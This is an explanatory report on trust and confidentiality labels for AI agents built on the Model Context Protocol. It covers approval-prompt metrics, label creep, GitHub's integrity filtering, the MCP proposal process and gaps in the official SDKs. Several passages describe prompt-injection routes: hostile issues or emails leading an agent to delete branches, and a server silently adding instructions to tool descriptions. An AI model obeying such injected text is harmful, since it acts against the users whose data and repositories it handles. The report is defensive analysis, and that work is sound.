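Software that finds a forbidden action can ask the user instead of refusing. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were lopsided because they ignored this. Researchers scored the protected agents on what they finished without any approval, and the unprotected agents as if a user had allowed everything. Products such as GitHub Copilot, however, already ask before consequential actions. If v(τ) is the number of tool calls in a run τ that need approval, the two measures they propose are

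- approval load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks
- TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, a model from 2025, were:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals (%) | Completed with unlimited approvals (%) | Approval load |
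|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Basic, asks only when a policy fails | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without asking for approval as the basic agent did with every action approved. On this benchmark, a stronger model that knew the rules made up for nearly all of the lost work. It cost 4 to 10 times as much per task as the basic agent with GPT-4o.

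Microsoft claims that labels reduce approval prompts, so that the user is consulted only when it matters. The table supports this, but the size of the reduction varies. Labels removed 22% of the basic agent's prompts with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, FIDES needed at least as many prompts as the basic agent with labels. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many as FIDES, partly because it finished more tasks and the measure counts only completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels also can't replace prompts meant to catch the model's own mistakes.

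All these counts come from logs of the agents' actions. No people took part, and the researchers assumed that a reviewer would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. How closely real reviewers match that assumption probably depends on how often they are interrupted. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit. Its results come from modelling, so they illustrate approval fatigue but don't measure it in people.

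Reports from users give more direct evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These figures don't measure how common fatigue is, because they leave out people who had no trouble.

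Labels could make the remaining prompts more informative. A dialog can show where the untrusted text came from or, as in the Teams example, who would gain access to a message. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show only the raw command on a single line. Microsoft reports no test of whether its dialogs help people make better decisions.

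Sandboxes can also reduce permission prompts, without using labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. However, this method can't protect individual documents.

Prudentia can also reduce the number of approval prompts by asking the user to endorse a whole text, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if the user overlooks an injection among the ten items, the endorsement covers it too, and the integrity rule will no longer stop it. Prudentia has no equivalent option for private data, because whether it is safe to share depends too much on the situation.

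### Coarse and fine labels

More precise labels would reduce creep at its source, but someone has to write them. Ntousakis, in a master's thesis at Brown University, argues that labelling individual data is hard at scale. His system, SAMOS, therefore labels only tools, marking each as high or low in confidentiality. Optional entries can list what else a tool may use, such as particular network addresses or folders.

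This adds little overhead but is imprecise. SAMOS can block an agent from privately comparing a public repository with a private one, which Microsoft's policy would allow because the agent posts nothing publicly. For work that needs both kinds of data, Ntousakis suggests a second agent with its own session. He tested SAMOS only on the GitHub attack and gives no figures for completed tasks. He calls manual labelling SAMOS's main limitation, so setting even two values per tool may be a burden across thousands of servers.

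The search for crash reports shows what each further degree of precision would gain:

| What carries the label | Work required | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, as in SAMOS | Two values for each tool | Private whatever it contains, unless separate tools search public and private repositories |
| The whole result, as on GitHub's server | A rule for each kind of result | Private because of one issue |
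| Each item or field, as Microsoft's gateway allows | A description of the result's structure, a labelling function and a policy for each tool | Nine public issues remain usable if the host keeps the tenth out of the context |

GitHub's package contains 17 labelling functions for a single server, most of them very short. Labelling individual fields takes more work, but CaMeL also needs part of that work, the description of a result's structure, to write its plans. Field labels are worth the effort only if the host can act on them. FIDES could keep the private issue in a variable and show the planning model the other nine, but a host that copies the whole list into the context gets no benefit from the labels.

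Siddiqui and colleagues tried to reduce creep after the model has read everything, by keeping only the labels of documents that the answer needed. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers with all the documents in its context.
2. Software removes the documents with the stricter label and measures how well the rest still support the same answer.
3. If the difference is small enough, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, and this answer gets the looser label.

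The test in the second step is

U(answer, all documents) − U(answer, remaining documents) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses, and U is higher the more probable the model finds the answer. Testing every possible selection of ten documents would take about a thousand comparisons. Since only the labels matter, two labels require just one. For the crash reports, the software would drop the private issue and check whether the nine public ones led to much the same summary. If so, the agent could post a summary written without the private issue.

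In more than 85% of cases involving conversations with agents, this method gave a looser label than the baseline, which had the model predict the label. Across three datasets, it found exactly the right label at least 75% of the time. The method requires extra computation for every answer, and it can't help when the answer actually depends on the private document. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could include the method, but they left it out for simplicity.

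### Triage and refactoring on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows avoids integrity label creep by removing text below a fixed minimum integrity level before the agent reads it. The agent keeps its freedom to act but cannot use the removed text. GitHub Next recommends different minimum levels for different jobs.

An agent that refactors code (reorganises it without changing what it does) can work at "merged", the highest level. It then sees only code that maintainers have accepted, and it loses little because it doesn't need strangers' comments. A triage agent, which sorts incoming bug reports, has to read what the public writes. GitHub Next suggests "unapproved" for this agent, which admits contributors but excludes accounts with no history in the project. A newcomer's first bug report may therefore never reach the agent. Lowering the minimum to "none" would let the report in, along with any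 injection from a new account.

Maintainers can let individual reports through the filter with an approval tag or, if they have set this up, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down from another maintainer overrides both. But somebody has to read a report before approving it, which is much of the work the triage agent was meant to save. The system also logs what it filters out, so a maintainer can start with a strict level, check the log and relax the level if it filters out too much.

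The other choice is to let the triage agent read everything but restrict what it can do afterwards. If it can only pick a tag from a fixed list, an injection can make it misfile a bug report but not publish private code, and nobody has to approve each tag.

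## Whether vendors will send and honour the same labels

GitHub can set its own trust levels for its workflows because it controls both the content and the filter. When an agent reads mail through one company's server and posts through another's, both companies and the maker of the host need a common field for the label and a common meaning for its values, and MCP had neither in late November 2026.

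### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

Any new field in MCP's messages needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* describe the route:

1. The author takes the idea to a working group and asks it to sponsor the proposal. If no sponsor comes forward within 180 days, the maintainers close the draft and mark it dormant, though the author can revive it by finding a sponsor later.
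2. The author builds a working prototype. Pseudocode or a design document is not enough.
3. The Core Maintainers, who decide on changes to the protocol, review the proposal at one of their fortnightly meetings. They weigh its benefit, its support and its fit with their roadmap, then accept it, reject it or send it back with comments.
4. The author writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation. If the proposal changes behaviour that other software can observe, somebody also has to write a conformance test, which checks whether an implementation follows the new rules.
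5. The sponsor marks the proposal as final.

Under step 4, a proposal needs no conformance test if it only adds annotations to the schema without changing which messages are valid. Optional label fields might therefore become final without any test of whether clients act on them. If a proposal required software to carry labels from one request to the next, as SEP-1913's propagation rules suggest, a test would have to cover that requirement, but it could not show that the labels are true.

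The Tool Annotations group, which is discussing SEP-1913, cannot sponsor the proposal because it is an interest group. According to a Model Context Protocol governance document, interest groups discuss problems and gather requirements, while working groups write proposals and code. The Tool Annotations group could start a working group, which the guidelines call the normal path, or turn to an existing one. The Interceptors Working Group is a plausible candidate because it deals with components that inspect the messages between clients and servers. The Model Context Protocol page on security describes these components as the main enforcement point for security decisions while an agent runs.

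Few people are doing this work. As of July 2026, the Model Context Protocol charter listed eight members of the Tool Annotations group: three from GitHub, two from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and one each from OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. Two of the GitHub members had also contributed to Microsoft's labelling prototype. The maintainers had written in March that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were taking part, but nobody from either company, or from Google, was on the list. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the MCP project, publishes advice on moving to new versions, but under the guidelines it has no role in deciding on proposals.

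Authors can also try an idea as an extension, an optional addition that a client and a server use only if both declare support for it. The guidelines recommend doing this first where the idea allows it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap post, working groups and interest groups may experiment in their own repositories before they write a formal proposal. The Tool Annotations group already has one. The extension becomes a beta after one accepted proposal and stable after another. Extensions have their own maintainers and version numbers, so a label's fields could change without a new edition of the whole specification.

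### Where the label proposals stood in November 2026

The July specification added no trust label, and on 28 November the Model Context Protocol index still listed no proposal for one, including SEP-1913, as accepted or final. The maintainers had not necessarily rejected SEP-1913, which the July copy of the charter still listed as a draft.

The next specification is due on 30 March 2027. According to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), a proposal must be final about two and a half months before the release that includes it, so the deadline for March is mid-January. Proposals that miss the deadline wait for a later release, and the one after March is due in late September 2027. Under rules the maintainers updated in autumn 2026, open proposals also need a sponsoring group before their next formal review. SEP-1913 had about seven weeks from the date of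 the index to complete every remaining step, so it looks unlikely to be included in the March release.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers aren't prioritising data labels either. Their August 2026 roadmap has five priority areas, and proposals outside them wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard. The area that covers security deals with how agents prove their identity and receive authority from users, not with how to label data.

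Trust labels might fit better under another of the five areas, which includes a redesign of tool results. At present, a server can return the same output as both text and structured data, and the server's developer cannot know which one a client will show the model. If the server labels only one, the model may read the other. Settling on a single format would solve this problem, but the prospect of one also gives people proposing labels a reason to wait.

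According to the same part of the roadmap, most developers have not adopted MCP's older labels, the content annotations such as `audience` and `priority`, and may not know what they are for. The maintainers want to find out whether the annotations could be useful on tool results, and will consider deprecating them if not.

The November index also listed no accepted or final version of Microsoft's planned proposal for labels and policies. WebMCP is being developed separately, under the W3C, so even if the MCP maintainers accepted SEP-1913, that would not determine how a browser handles `untrustedContentHint`.

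### Use of the existing hints

MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025, so their uptake gives some idea of how widely a new label might be adopted. In the random sample of registry servers, fewer than two in five had annotated their tools. The sample did not weight servers by number of users, so it is weak evidence of how often agents encounter annotated tools.

Clients used the hints even less. The March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog reports that no client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed annotations in approval prompts. Clients varied in how strictly they followed the cautious defaults for missing hints. Most clients that used annotations did so to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

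The read-only mode of GitHub's server, which offers only tools that change nothing, was the closest thing to a filter, and about 17% of users had turned it on. The post doesn't give the number of users or the period. The figure is also weak evidence about cooperation between vendors, because GitHub both classifies the tools and removes those that can make changes, so the user's client doesn't need to interpret any label.

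The protocol is much more widely used than its hints. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July specification reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main official SDKs (software development kits, the libraries that handle MCP's messages for programmers). So many developers rely on these libraries that a label's success depends heavily on what they do by default.

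### What the official libraries leave out

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, compared MCP's ten official SDKs with the June 2025 specification. They counted 275 rules, of which only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are required only in certain circumstances, and 138 are recommendations or options.

The software listed each library's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. A language model then assessed whether the relevant code implemented each rule. It reported 1,270 omissions, ranging from 80 in the Go library to more than 200 in the PHP library. Human reviewers checked 20 omissions per library and confirmed 86% overall, but only 13 of the 20 for Python.

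The specification recommends that servers declaring support for tool-change notices send one whenever their tools change. The TypeScript library does this automatically. The Python library has a function for sending the notice, but the code that adds a tool never calls that function. Yang and colleagues describe how a hostile server could exploit this omission to add new instructions to a tool's description without the client noticing.

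The omission explains how honest servers fail better than it explains an attack, because a hostile server could withhold the notice whatever library its developer used. A developer who uses the Python library may assume that it notifies clients of each change, when in fact it sends nothing. Labels could go missing in the same way if a library defined the field but left every programmer to remember to fill it in.

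Across the ten libraries, developers had omitted roughly 46% of MCP's unconditional rules and roughly the same share of its optional and conditional ones. (The paper's totals contain small inconsistencies, but not enough to change the comparison.) Yang and colleagues blame MCP's many optional rules and write that developers tend to follow the mandatory ones, but their figures don't support this. Making a label compulsory would therefore not be enough to get it into every library.

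The paper's estimate of the danger is also doubtful. In a second round of analysis, a language model rated 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, so its ratings hardly separated serious gaps from trivial ones. The maintainers' response is better evidence. They acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports that Yang and colleagues submitted, and gave five high priority.

Implementations may follow new rules more closely than old ones. Many proposals now need conformance tests, and the maintainers use the same tests to score the official libraries, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. The maintainers also invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their tool to this testing. But a proposal can still become final before the official libraries support it. Even when a library supports a label, the developer of each server still has to decide whether a piece of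 text should be labelled trusted.

### The same word with different meanings

Developers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) software have already agreed once on shared names in the free-form `_meta` field. Several libraries and tools were using the field to carry trace identifiers, which let engineers follow one request through several systems. An MCP proposal warned that traces would break if developers chose different names, and the July specification then fixed the names of the three trace fields. Microsoft's `com.github.ifc/labels` could become a standard in the same way.

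Agreeing on names was enough for tracing because software only has to copy an identifier and match it. A host that receives the label "untrusted" has to know what the word means before it can decide whether to allow a payment. Microsoft and GitHub worked on their labels together, yet their published descriptions use the words differently:

| Content | GitHub's labelling package | Microsoft's post | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
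|---|---|---|---|
| Code on the default branch of a public repository | untrusted | untrusted | merged (the highest level) |
| Issue in a private repository | untrusted | trusted | approved |
| Code on the default branch of a private repository | trusted | trusted | merged |

The package's documentation on pkg.go.dev, which covers functions added up to version 1.3.0, says that code in a public repository is untrusted because anyone can get text into it through a pull request. GitHub Next's levels also take vetting into account, so the same code gets the highest level once a maintainer has merged it. Both approaches are reasonable, because a maintainer who merges a pull request has probably checked that the code works but may have missed an instruction to AI agents in a code comment.

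The package applies its test for trust inconsistently. It labels releases as trusted because only people with push access can publish them. Merging a pull request also requires push access, but under the package's rules a merge is not a reason to trust the code.

Microsoft's post counts issues in private repositories as trusted because only people with access to the repository can file them. The package labels every issue as untrusted because an attacker could control its text. This could happen even in a private repository if, for example, an employee pasted a customer's complaint into an issue. Microsoft's post adds that Agentic Workflows makes choices similar to Microsoft's, which is roughly true of private repositories but not of merged public code.

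Some of these differences arise because the labels serve different purposes. The package supplies labels to a separate service that limits what an agent may do after reading something, whereas Agentic Workflows uses its levels to decide what the agent may read. Neither system could adopt the other's labels unchanged. If the filter in Agentic Workflows admitted only what the package calls trusted, an agent refactoring a public project could not read the project's code. If the enforcement service treated all merged code as trusted, an injection that got past code review could trigger actions that the integrity rule is meant to block.

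The labels for private issues differ between Microsoft's post and the package, and a difference of purpose does not explain this, since both describe labels from the same server. Suppose the pasted complaint contains an instruction to delete a branch, and the host allows deletions only in a trusted context. The host would let the agent delete the branch under the labels in Microsoft's post but would refuse or ask the user under the package's labels, even though both would arrive in the same field and format.

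A standard could avoid some of this by having servers send facts instead of judgments about trust. A server would report, for example, that the author is not a member of the project and that a maintainer approved the text, and each host would decide how far to trust it. GitHub Next's software already collects such facts before it assigns a level. But the facts differ from one service to another, since an email has no maintainer and nobody merges it. A standard would therefore need either facts general enough for every service or a separate list for each. The Tool Annotations group's charter leaves open the related question of whether MCP should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary that developers can extend.

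### Who does the work and who benefits

Server developers must do most of the labelling, but much of the benefit goes to others. If GitHub's server correctly marks a hostile issue as untrusted, the label may protect data from another company's payroll server. Sending the label may even put the developer at a disadvantage, because hosts will prompt users more often about that server's results than about those of a competitor that sends no labels.

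Whether honest labelling pays depends on how hosts treat a missing label. Let c be the number of times a host interrupts the user because of a server's result. Suppose that

c(missing) < c(untrusted)

A developer whose server returns text by strangers can then spare users some interruptions by sending no label. If instead

c(missing) ≥ c(untrusted)

the developer gains nothing by leaving the label out, and one whose data really is trustworthy can reduce interruptions by labelling it. This rule also rewards a false claim that data is trusted, so a host can apply it only to servers it has reason to believe.

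MCP's defaults for tool hints follow the stricter rule, which assumes the worst about any unannotated tool. While labels are rare, a host that applied this rule would constantly interrupt its users. Relaxing the rule makes the host easier to use, but it removes server developers' main reason to send labels. This may be why clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

A label can be missing because the server is older than the standard, or because its developer forgot it or was unsure what to write. If the standard doesn't define what a host should assume when a label is missing, two hosts will treat the same server differently. Even a single vendor can be inconsistent, as Microsoft was when it published two different defaults for unlabelled tools in its Agent Framework.

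An extension would make a missing label less ambiguous. Because clients and servers declare which extensions they support, a host could distinguish a server that doesn't support labels from one that does but omitted one. It could reasonably treat the second server's omission more cautiously, or report it to the developer as a fault. A server could also skip labelling for clients that don't support the extension.

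The conflict of interest largely disappears when one organisation runs both the server and the host, because the organisation that does the work of labelling also benefits from it. GitHub is in this position with Agentic Workflows, and so is any company whose agents use its own internal servers. A company can also put a gateway such as Microsoft's in front of other vendors' servers and add the missing labels itself. Labels will probably spread in these settings first, well before a user can install an unfamiliar server and expect it to label its results.

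### What industry guidance asks for

Customers could change the incentives by demanding labels when they choose a server, but a leading industry guide to MCP does not tell them to. The Coalition for Secure AI is a project of OASIS, an organisation that develops technical standards. In January 2026 its governing board approved a paper on the subject, with editors from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes almost forty threats and eleven groups of controls. Among other things, it recommends that organisations:

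- trace every request back to the user or agent that started it;
- give servers only the permissions they need and run them in sandboxes;
- verify signatures on a server's code before installing it;
- log which tools an agent used, with what arguments and in response to which prompt.

None of the eleven groups covers labelling content by its origin or trustworthiness. The paper mentions tool annotations mainly to repeat the specification's warning about untrusted servers. It recommends treating all content a server returns as untrusted and validating it strictly.

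A host that followed the coalition's advice exactly would need no integrity labels from servers, because it would give all outside text the same label. After any tool result, it would also have to treat the context as untrusted and enforce every restriction that applies to untrusted contexts. Reliable labels would let the host make exceptions, such as for GitHub's branch names. The advice doesn't replace confidentiality labels.

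The coalition describes its paper as guidance, so its recommendations are only advice, even though many contain the word "must", including one that developers sign all server code and list its components. The "must" rules in MCP's specification are slightly stronger, because software that breaks them does not conform to the protocol, but the libraries' omissions show that developers often break them anyway. The coalition also doubts that general frameworks are sufficient, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It argues that these frameworks assume components behave predictably, whereas MCP gives a language model a central role in security decisions.

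None of these documents creates a legal duty to label a model's inputs, and the coalition's paper excludes legal compliance from its scope. The labelling duty in the European Union's AI Act covers content that AI systems generate, not text that they read, so it would not oblige GitHub to mark a stranger's bug report. A customer can still require labels by contract. The coalition recommends that organisations keep a list of approved servers, each with a documented security review, and a large customer could refuse to list any server that doesn't label its results.
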